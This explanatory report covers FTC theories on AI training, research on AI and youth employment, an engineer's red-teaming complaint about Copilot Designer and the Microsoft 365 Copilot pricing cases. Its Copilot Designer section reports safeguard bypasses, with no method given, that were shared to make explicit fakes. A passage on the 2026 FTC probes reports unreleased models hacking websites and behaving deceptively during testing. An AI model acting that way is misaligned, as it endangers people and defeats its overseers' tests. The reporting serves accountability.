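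Both the report and the comment that the FTC had sent to the US Copyright Office on 30 October set out the theory that a company might break the law by training an AI tool on protected work without the creator's consent, or by selling output that imitates the creator's style or likeness. The case would be stronger if the company deceived buyers, exploited the creator's reputation or reduced the value of their work. Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices might apply, as might its ban on unfair methods of competition.

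The FTC said that copyright infringement can also be unfair competition, which few people would dispute, but it added that conduct "consistent with the copyright laws nevertheless may violate Section 5". The FTC could therefore take action against a developer for training an image generator even if a court had ruled that the training was fair use.

In support, the staff report cites a 1937 appeals court decision stating that a copyright "is not a license to engage in unfair competition". This is weaker support than it looks, because on its face the line concerns copyright owners who use their copyright as an excuse for unfair conduct. A developer relying on fair use owns no copyright in the training data and argues instead that the law lets it use other people's copyrighted work.

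The comment also argued that legal uncertainty around training could entrench the largest technology companies. They can afford exclusive licences for training data and can promise to cover their customers' legal costs, as Microsoft does for business users of GitHub Copilot. Smaller rivals may be unable to do either.

### The theory applied to an illustrator

A 2022 policy statement sets out how the FTC identifies an unfair method of competition. *Generative AI*, a law review article by Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan that is critical of the theory, explains the two steps. First, the conduct must be something a company does in the marketplace that affects competition, rather than a feature of the market such as high entry costs. Second, the conduct must be unfair, which depends on whether it is coercive, exploitative, deceptive or similar, and whether it tends to harm competitive conditions.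 Strong evidence on one of these criteria can make up for weaker evidence on the other, and the FTC need not prove that harm has occurred.

If a company trained an image generator on an illustrator's pictures and sold the results under her name, buyers would think they were getting her work, and she would lose both sales and control of her reputation. The FTC would have a good case against the company, but it would also have one if the company had hired a human forger to make the pictures.

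Suppose the company labels every picture as AI-generated and never mentions her. Buyers get more fox pictures, probably at a lower price, which competition law usually counts as a benefit. The FTC could call the training exploitative and argue that quality will fall over time if illustrators can no longer earn a living. That is possible, but the staff report raised it as a question to investigate, and the agency would need evidence. The consumer half of Section 5 would be even harder to use, because it requires substantial injury to consumers and the illustrator is a competitor.

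Pirated training data falls between these cases. A developer that takes pictures from a pirate site avoids the licence fees an honest rival pays, so the rival is at a disadvantage for obeying the law. This is perhaps the best use of the theory beyond simple deception, but it depends on the copying being illegal.

### The objection from copyright law

Stout and colleagues argue that the FTC's theory stretches competition law into territory that Congress assigned to copyright. Fair use is meant to balance the interests of authors against those of people who build on their work. If the FTC could punish a use that copyright law permits, developers would face two conflicting federal statutes, and winning a fair use case would not protect them from the FTC.

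They compare the theory with earlier cases in which the FTC challenged companies over patents. In the 1990s and 2000s it accused several firms, including Dell and the memory-chip designer Rambus, of hiding patents while an industry agreed on a technical standard. Once the standard was widely adopted, the firms could demand payment. The FTC objected to the deception, not to owning or enforcing a patent. An appeals court still threw out its order against Rambus because the FTC had not proved that the standard would have been different without the deception. Training on published pictures may involve no deception.

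Courts have similarly held that federal copyright law generally displaces state unfair-competition claims unless they allege something more than copying. Judge Tigar dismissed such a claim in the Copilot case. As the article accepts, these rulings do not bind the FTC, because the agency enforces a federal statute. But they suggest that judges would ask the FTC what was unfair about the training apart from the copying.

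The objection is strong but goes too far in places. Congress deliberately made Section 5 broader than the main antitrust laws, and the article gives examples of the FTC acting against conduct that another statute did not forbid, such as inviting a competitor to collude when the competitor never agrees. A fair use ruling settles whether a company infringed copyright but does not settle whether it misled its customers. The article's proposal would limit the FTC to cases where a court has found infringement without fair use. Applied strictly, that limit could exclude an AI copycat sold under a living artist's name, because copyright does not protect style.

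The case for treating training as fair use is stronger on the question of market power. A start-up can use the same public pictures as Microsoft without paying if training is fair use. If the FTC treated unlicensed training as unfair, developers would need licences, which large companies can afford more easily, so a rule intended to reduce the largest firms' power might increase it.

### The change of policy after 2025

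Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair in January 2025. That March the agency removed four years of business guidance from its website, including material on AI, according to a Wired report quoted by Common Dreams.

The FTC showed its new approach more clearly in a case about Rytr, an AI writing tool. In 2024 it accused the company of providing a feature that could produce detailed fake customer reviews, and Rytr accepted an order against offering it. On 22 December 2025 the agency set the order aside, finding that the facts in its own complaint did not show a violation. Its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, said that condemning a technology merely because people could misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". The law firm Proskauer concluded that the FTC had become unwilling to bring cases based mainly on speculative harm or a broad reading of Section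 5. A case against an image generator for the work it might take from illustrators would rely on both.

The FTC is still concerned with workers. In April 2026 it ordered the pest-control company Rollins to stop enforcing agreements that kept more than 18,000 employees from joining competitors. But those agreements are contracts between an employer and its staff, and the maker of an image generator has no such contract with the illustrators whose pictures it uses.

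The FTC's most recent proposal on AI output has a different purpose. In July 2026 the agency warned that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws, as reported in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. EFF joined others in asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government should not decide what is true (Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

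A future commission could still return to Khan's theory. The FTC does not seem to have revoked the 2022 policy statement, although Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce has urged it to. In September 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador set out an ambitious plan for using the agency's own power over unfair methods of competition, which it has rarely invoked (Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*). It is unclear whether Meador would use that power to protect artists.

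### Employment among young programmers

Much better data on jobs has appeared since the roundtable, mostly about office employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do and divides them into five groups.

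Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Software development is among the most exposed occupations, and in the August 2025 version of the study, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

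Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. This distinction is based on data about how people use Claude, Anthropic's model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these findings are descriptive and do not estimate what AI caused. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Rising interest rates are a common alternative explanation for the weak market in software jobs, but the gap persists when the researchers adjust for them or exclude computer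 occupations and technology firms. It also kept growing long after rates peaked. There is therefore fairly good evidence that something is happening to young workers in exposed jobs, but how much of it is due to AI remains uncertain.

Other studies have found similar declines in hiring among young workers in exposed jobs in the US and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Several have found little effect on workers as a whole. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Through 2024, AI chatbots had close to zero effect on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than about 2%. Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, found that the mix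 of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet arrived.

These results can all be true, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and a serious problem for them may barely affect an average. The ADP data show no widespread job loss. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%.

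### Commissions for illustrators

The ADP study provides very little evidence about illustrators, because it covers full-time employees and many artists work for themselves. Its main measure of exposure also concerns language models, not image generators.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, examined more than a million job advertisements posted on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators became widely available, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% compared with those for work that depends more on manual skills. Advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% on the same comparison within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

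The study supports what Ortiz and Zapata told the FTC better than anything in the staff report, but it only measures advertisements on one website in the technology's first year or so. Some clients may have taken their work elsewhere, and the study does not show what happened to the income of illustrators with regular customers.

### Evidence about particular tools

None of these studies can show how many jobs GitHub Copilot or DALL-E replaced. The ADP researchers know each worker's occupation, but their exposure measure does not record which AI tools the employer bought. They also start from the release of ChatGPT, five months after Copilot went on general sale. The freelance study has similar difficulty separating the image tools, because DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all became available to the public within a few weeks of each other in 2022.

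To isolate the effect of GitHub Copilot, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) gave access to a randomly chosen share of nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. This effect on output does not translate directly into jobs. A company whose programmers get more done might hire fewer of them, or it might take on projects that used to be too expensive. An authority that wanted to hold GitHub responsible for lost jobs would need to compare what employers did after adopting Copilot with what similar employers did without it. That comparison would be difficult because companies that adopt AI early tend to differ from others in many ways.

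### Official counts of AI layoffs

Governments have begun asking employers whether AI is behind their layoffs. US federal law generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give sixty days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not require them to say whether AI played a part. In March 2025 New York added a question to its notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. By early 2026 employers had reportedly filed hundreds of notices, and none had answered yes.

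That result is hard to believe as a measure of AI's effects. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks public announcements, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers had attributed to AI. Neither number is reliable. Employers may blame AI in press releases because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, but they gain only unwelcome attention by reporting it on a government form. Many layoffs also have several causes.

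In November 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they decided not to fill. The Department of Labor would publish the results. The bill does not appear to have become law.

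The question about unfilled jobs is the most useful part, because the ADP study traced the gap for young workers mainly to reduced hiring. New York's form cannot capture reduced hiring, since a company that never hires a junior programmer has nobody to lay off. Freelance illustrators would be missing from both counts, because a client who stops commissioning pictures has not cut a job.

### Labour authorities and the toolmakers

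No labour authority appears to have acted against the maker of a coding assistant or image generator over the work its tool displaces. Labour law mostly governs relations between employers and their own workers. It gives Microsoft duties towards the programmers it employs, but not towards a programmer whom another company replaces with Copilot.

Unions can challenge employers over their use of AI. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which had used an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. The union said the company had replaced actors' work without first bargaining over the change. The charge did not accuse the developer of the voice technology.

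The Department of Labor investigated whether Scale AI, which hires large numbers of people to label and check AI training data, was complying with the law on their pay and working conditions. The department dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

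## The complaint about DALL-E 3 and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's consumer-protection powers are poorly suited to the complaints that artists brought to the agency's 2023 roundtable, but better suited to cases where an image generator harms or misleads its users. On 6 March 2024, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator based on DALL-E 3. He said that it sometimes added sexual content that users had not requested, and that Microsoft still marketed it as safe for children. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but does not appear to have announced any action on it.

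### The deleted post

Jones had worked at Microsoft for about six years and had no part in developing the image generator, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He tested it in his spare time by red teaming, or trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. In early December 2023 he found a way past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did.

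After more tests, Jones decided that the problem went beyond one flaw. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He argued that adding filters to a finished model was not enough, and that OpenAI should remove harmful images from the training data and would probably have to retrain the model. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the post. His manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete it immediately, and he did.

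In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached, Jones (2024) said that the lawyers had never explained their demand and that he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed his warning on to OpenAI's board. This is only his account. A company may have good reason to keep an unfixed security flaw quiet, but the post did not explain how to exploit this one.

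### The letter to lawmakers

On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to Washington State's two senators, to Representative Adam Smith and to Bob Ferguson, then the state's attorney general. Explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had recently spread online, and the news site 404 Media had linked them to a group that shared ways around the safeguards on tools such as Microsoft Designer. Jones wrote that he had warned of this kind of abuse. He asked the officials to look into DALL-E 3 and the companies selling it, and called on the government to create a system for reporting AI risks. In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

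GeekWire reported on the letter and included replies from both companies. Microsoft said it had confirmed that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image tools, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. OpenAI told Engadget much the same about its systems. The replies addressed only the security flaw. In the following weeks, Jones pressed hardest on a different complaint, about images that users could generate without any special technique.

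### Harmful pictures from ordinary requests

Jones typed only "car accident" into Copilot Designer, and one picture showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. Others showed women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past the car. The prompt "pro-choice" produced demons eating infants and Darth Vader holding a drill to a baby's head. Jones got other pictures of teenagers with realistic assault rifles, and of underage drinking and drug use. Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* also lists pictures of Disney-branded handguns and beer cans.

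Engadget reported that the broadcaster CNBC recreated nearly all of these results with the standard version of the tool, so ordinary customers could have seen them too. Some of the examples are stronger evidence against Microsoft than others. Someone who types "car accident", perhaps for a school poster on road safety, would not expect the lingerie that appeared in the results. Jones got the armed teenagers by asking for teenagers playing with assault rifles, so the user knew what to expect, although a filter should perhaps have refused the request.

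Jones argued that both companies had known about the problem since before DALL-E 3's release in October 2023. He quoted OpenAI's safety report, which said that harmless prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", especially in pictures of women. "DALL·E-early" was an early version of the model, so the passage shows that OpenAI knew of the tendency, but not that it persisted in the released version. The evidence that it persisted comes from Jones's and CNBC's pictures.

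Jones told the Associated Press that many of the problems did not arise in ChatGPT, which used the same model with different safeguards (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed many of them without waiting for OpenAI to retrain DALL-E 3.

### What Jones asked for

Jones first asked Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it had better safeguards. He repeated the request on 14 February in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. When the company refused, he suggested that it add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". According to his letter to the FTC, Microsoft had done neither by 6 March.

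On the same day, he asked Microsoft's board for independent reviews of the legal department's demand, the decision to market the tool without disclosing known risks, and how the company handled reports about AI safety. He wrote that the reporting address forwarded messages to five employees and gave no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that reports about the tool never reached its team.

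He asked much less of the FTC. In his letter to Lina Khan, then its chair, he asked for help educating the public, particularly parents and teachers who might recommend the tool for schoolwork, about its risks. He also hoped the agency would work with companies on clearer disclosure. He did not mention Section 5 or ask for an investigation, although the FTC could have opened one without being asked.

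### Microsoft's changes to the tool

Microsoft said it appreciated employees' testing and encouraged them to use its internal channels so that it could "appropriately validate and test their concerns", as quoted in Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*. The reply is odd because the complainant's letters describe three months of using those channels.

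Two days after the letters, The Decoder reported that Copilot had begun blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to show children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. Users who tried a blocked prompt saw a notice that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access" (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*). Microsoft said the changes came from its continuous monitoring of the tool. The company had already strengthened Designer's safeguards after the reports about fake pornography, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*.

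The new blocks closely matched Jones's examples but did little about the underlying problem. Copilot still produced violent crash scenes and Disney characters. Blocking a whole phrase also stops legitimate uses. For example, campaigners on either side of the abortion debate could no longer use the phrase to make a poster. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market in response to Jones, and he kept his job.

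### The complaint as a deception case

Jones's letters point to four statements or omissions that the FTC could call deceptive. The FTC would not have to prove that Microsoft intended to deceive anyone.

| Statement or omission | How it could mislead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "E for Everyone" app rating | A parent may think that a child will not see sexual pictures | How the app came to have this rating is unclear |
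| "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." | It may suggest that the tool suits children | It may only mean that Copilot is easy to get, and the Super Bowl advertisement promoted Copilot in general |
| No prominent warning about unrequested sexual images | Parents and teachers lack a fact they would want | The FTC must show that silence left a false impression |
| "Robust internal reporting channels" | Jones described a shared email address with no tracking | Few people choose an image generator for this reason |

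The rating looks like the best of these, especially combined with the missing warning. It is specific, which makes it much easier to prove false than a slogan. Parents also rely on such ratings, and Jones had told Microsoft why he thought this one was wrong.

Even the case about the rating lacks an important figure, the total number of pictures Jones generated, which his letters do not give. CNN reported that he collected more than 200 troubling pictures, which would be about one in ten if he generated 2,000 and about one in 500 if he generated 100,000. If thirty pupils each made twenty pictures for a school project, the class would still see about one troubling picture at the lower rate, which many parents would want to know beforehand. But Jones was looking for failures, so his rate would probably overstate what an ordinary class would see.

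The FTC would also need the exact wording of Microsoft's safety claims, any warnings in its terms of use, the company's own test results, and records of when managers learned about the problem. User complaints would help. Jones said the Copilot team received more than 1,000 pieces of critical feedback a day, but he did not say how many were about sexual or violent pictures.

### The complaint as an unfairness case

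Even if Microsoft's advertising were accurate, the FTC could argue that selling the tool in this condition was unfair. It would then have to show substantial injury, which is the weakest point in Jones's complaint. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. The statement gives the example of an advertisement that merely offends some viewers.

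Jones wrote that pictures of armed teenagers could psychologically harm children who had lived through gun violence in schools. That would be a health injury if the FTC could prove it, but Jones did not identify a child harmed by the tool in the letters or cite research on people who had seen its pictures. The Taylor Swift images are a clearer example of injury, but the injury was to the person depicted, who may never have used the tool. Congress addressed such images separately in the Take It Down Act of 2025.

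The other parts of the unfairness test are easier to meet. A user cannot reasonably avoid a sexual picture that the prompt gave no reason to expect, at least the first time. The FTC would weigh the injury against the benefits of selling the tool without better filters or a warning, not against the tool's benefits as a whole. ChatGPT's safeguards suggest that better filters were practical, and a warning would have cost Microsoft very little.

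The current FTC might distinguish between Jones's examples. In the Rytr case, it reasoned that a technology should not be condemned merely because it could be misused. That reasoning would help Microsoft with the Taylor Swift images and with any example that depended on bypassing a filter. It would not help much with the "car accident" example, because the user did not misuse the tool.

### No public action by the FTC

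The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but declined to comment further. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a lawsuit, a settlement or a published decision to close an inquiry into Copilot Designer. A confidential inquiry remains possible, but many FTC investigations lead to no enforcement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*.

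Two later events could be mistaken for a response to Jones. In April 2025 two Democrats in the House of Representatives listed Microsoft among the companies under FTC investigation (Garcia and Nadler, 2025). They were probably referring to the separate competition inquiry described in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). In June 2025 an advertising-industry body, which is not a government agency, recommended that Microsoft modify or drop some claims about Microsoft 365 Copilot. But those claims concerned productivity and the Business Chat feature, according to *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (BBB National Programs, 2025).

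### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC had already used its compulsory powers to investigate OpenAI, which built DALL-E. On 13 July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a leaked civil investigative demand to the company. The twenty-page document contained 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security, or to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm" (Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023)).

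The agency's questions about reputation concerned false or disparaging statements that OpenAI's models might make about real people. It also asked where the training data came from, how OpenAI removed personal information from it, and about a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It requested advertisements to compare OpenAI's claims about accuracy and reliability with the company's internal records. It also asked how OpenAI assessed safety before releasing "a new Large Language Model Product" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). A similar question to Microsoft about Copilot Designer could have produced much of the evidence missing from Jones's complaint.

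The National (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was disappointed by the leak but promised to cooperate and said "we are confident we follow the law". Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), objected more strongly in a letter to Khan. He argued that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use and had no authority over its design. He compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls. He also thought questions about bias and disinformation threatened free speech.

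Cruz asked whether the FTC had evidence giving it reason to believe that OpenAI had broken the law. That is a higher standard than the one he quoted earlier in the letter, which requires only reason to believe that the recipient has relevant evidence. The lower standard makes sense because an agency that already had proof would have less need to ask for documents. His objection about speech is stronger. Asking whether OpenAI lied about its product's accuracy is ordinary consumer protection, but penalising the company because its model expressed the wrong opinion would go beyond that.

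The FTC's demand probably did not cover DALL-E. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) describes the demand as concerning products and services relating to "Large Language Models such as ChatGPT", whereas the image generator OpenAI then offered was a diffusion model. DALL-E 3 was not yet available to the public. Codex, as a language model, fits the description better, but accounts of the demand do not mention it or GitHub Copilot. Garcia and Nadler still listed OpenAI as under investigation in April 2025, and the FTC has not announced a result.

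### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed a new investigation, opened that summer, of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which news reports called subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed the demands on 15 October and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

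Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than fifty pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. In some of the incidents, unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during testing. The 2023 inquiry, by contrast, was mainly about what a chatbot might reveal or falsely say about someone. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may again compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

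On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It sent similar demands to individuals at other AI companies but did not name them (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day, and said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC does not appear to have charged either company by early December.

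Public accounts of the 2026 demands do not name any image generator or coding assistant. Both companies sell coding tools and OpenAI sells an image generator, so broad questions about safeguards could cover these products, but the FTC has not published the text of the demands. Microsoft and GitHub are not among the known recipients, although the agency has said it will send demands to more organisations.

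A separate lawsuit is closer to Jones's argument. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

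## Microsoft's Copilot subscriptions: pricing and market power

The disputes over the price of Copilot concern the assistant and the Designer image tool that Microsoft added to Microsoft 365, not GitHub Copilot. Consumer authorities in Australia, Italy and Britain are examining whether Microsoft told home subscribers clearly what these additions would cost and how to avoid paying for them. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain are asking whether Microsoft's strength in business software lets it shut out rival AI tools. None of these cases involves Shane Jones's complaint that Designer was unsafe for children.

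### How the price went up

Microsoft sells two home versions of Microsoft 365, Personal and Family, by monthly or annual subscription. It added Copilot to both in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025. In Britain, existing subscribers could use the new features at no extra cost until their subscription period ended, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Microsoft then moved them automatically to a more expensive plan that included the features, unless they opted out.

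To opt out, subscribers had to switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price but left out Copilot. Microsoft did not offer this plan to new customers (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), existing customers in Australia were offered it only after they opened the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account, selected "Cancel subscription" and reached the next page. Subscribers who wanted to keep using Word had little reason to start cancelling.

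The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes one customer who bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024. Microsoft announced the price rise in a blog post that October. On 9 January 2025 it emailed the customer that it was adding AI features and that the price would rise to A$159 from 19 April. It emailed again on 13 April, repeating the new price and explaining that the customer could avoid it by cancelling at least two days before the renewal date. Neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned the Classic plan. Microsoft renewed the subscription at A$159 on 19 April.

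### The cost to one household

The Australian prices for a year were as follows.

| Plan | Old price | New price with Copilot | Classic price | Extra cost of Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | A$109 | A$50 |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | A$139 | A$40 |

Suppose a household renewed its Family plan for A$179 in March 2025 and again in March 2026. The Classic plan would have cost A$139 each time, so the household paid A$80 extra for Copilot over the two renewals. A family that used the assistant every week may have thought this reasonable. But if nobody ever opened it, and the parents would have chosen the Classic plan had they known it existed, they lost the whole A$80.

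The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers. If all of them had paid for a year with Copilot but would have preferred the Classic plan, their combined loss would be A$108 million if they all had Family plans, which cost A$40 a year more than Classic, or A$135 million if they all had Personal plans, which cost A$50 more. The true figure must be lower, because some people wanted Copilot. The ACCC believes "many" customers would have switched, but it gives no estimate.

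### Australia's court case

The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. Australian law prohibits false or misleading statements about goods, services and their prices, and the regulator does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead. The ACCC argues that the blog post and the two emails presented subscribers with a false choice between paying more for Copilot and cancelling. The case covers Microsoft 365 home plans but not business plans.

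An email can mislead by leaving something out, even if everything it says is accurate. Microsoft could argue that its emails correctly stated the price, the date and how to cancel, and that anyone who began cancelling would have seen the cheaper offer. But the emails did not tell subscribers that they could keep their current plan at its current price. The ACCC would probably have had no case if each email had included one sentence saying so.

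The regulator also alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plans to move more people onto the more expensive ones. It can win without proving this, though courts usually impose larger penalties for deliberate conduct. The public evidence of intent is fairly limited. Putting the cheaper plan on the cancellation page could mean Microsoft wanted to hide it, but companies also commonly save their best offers for customers who are about to leave. Internal documents may show Microsoft's motive. There is better evidence that the plan was hard to find, since the ACCC itself relied on reports from customers who found it while cancelling.

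The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, the maximum is A$50 million or 30% of the company's turnover during the period of the breach, whichever is greater. If a quarter of the 2.7 million customers would have switched to the Classic plan, Microsoft's gain over one year would be between A$27 million and A$34 million, and three times that would be roughly A$80 million to A$100 million. The court can set a penalty far below the maximum, and the ACCC has declined to predict one.

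Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claims, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 the company wrote to Australian subscribers to apologise, and offered to refund the difference to those who switched to a Classic plan by the end of the year. The offer did not help people who overlooked the message, or those who had paid for Copilot unwillingly and then decided to keep it. The ACCC is asking the court to impose penalties and order redress for affected subscribers.

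Angus Witherby, a planning consultant and Microsoft customer, noticed the increase only when Microsoft charged him more than usual. He wanted a refund of the difference, not just a credit, according to eWEEK's *Australia Targets Microsoft in Lawsuit Over AI-Related 365 Price Rises*. The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled on the ACCC's case by early December 2026.

### The investigations in Italy and Britain

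Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into Microsoft on 26 June 2026. It said Microsoft might not have made it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, and might have made the price increase hard to refuse by placing customers on the more expensive plan by default (Calatayud (2026), in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*). Of the three consumer authorities, only the AGCM named Designer, the image tool, when announcing its case. Microsoft said it would cooperate and was committed to complying with Italian consumer law.

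The Italian authority is relying on rules against unfair commercial practices, which come from a 2005 EU directive. They apply when a company gives false information, or omits or obscures information an average consumer needs, in a way likely to change the consumer's decision. According to 9colonne's *Antitrust watchdog targets Microsoft over hidden price hikes and default auto renewals*, the authority thinks Microsoft presented the information in fragments and left cancellation as the only alternative. The Australian complaint differs slightly because the regulator says a third option existed and Microsoft hid it.

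Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its consumer case on 27 July 2026. In Britain, an annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, so a customer who renewed by default paid £25 more, an increase of 42%. The CMA is examining whether customers had the key facts about the plans, including the price difference, before they had to decide. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the official case page, says readers should not assume that Microsoft has broken the law.

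The penalty Microsoft could face in Britain is less clear. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Those powers apply only to conduct from that month onwards, and Microsoft began adding Copilot to British plans in January. The case page refers to the Enterprise Act 2002, an older law under which the CMA must ask a court for an order and cannot impose a fine. But the reference is in a note on personal data, so it may not show which powers the CMA will use for renewals after April.

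| | Australia | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | False or misleading statements | Unfair commercial practices | Suspected breach of consumer law through misleading information |
| Form | Lawsuit by the regulator | Investigation | Investigation |
| Customers affected | About 2.7 million, according to the ACCC | No figure announced | No figure announced |
| Highest penalty | A$50 million or more for each breach | Normally €10 million | A court order under the older law; 10% of turnover under the newer one |
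| Refunds | Offered to people who switched to Classic by the end of 2025 | None announced | None announced |
| Stage in December 2026 | Before the Federal Court | Open, no finding | Gathering evidence; next update due by the end of the year |

The Australian case is the most advanced, but a ruling there would not bind the authorities in Italy or Britain. The emails may also have been worded differently in different countries. A judgment could still influence the other two cases, since all three concern the same change to the same product, and the ACCC alleges that Microsoft's American parent company wrote the messages sent to Australians.

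### From misleading emails to market power

Consumer law does not prevent Microsoft from raising prices or adding features that some customers don't want. If Microsoft had abolished the old plan instead of keeping it as Classic, its emails would have described the choices correctly, but households would have had fewer options. An objection to that would have to be based on competition law, which limits how a company may use its market power.

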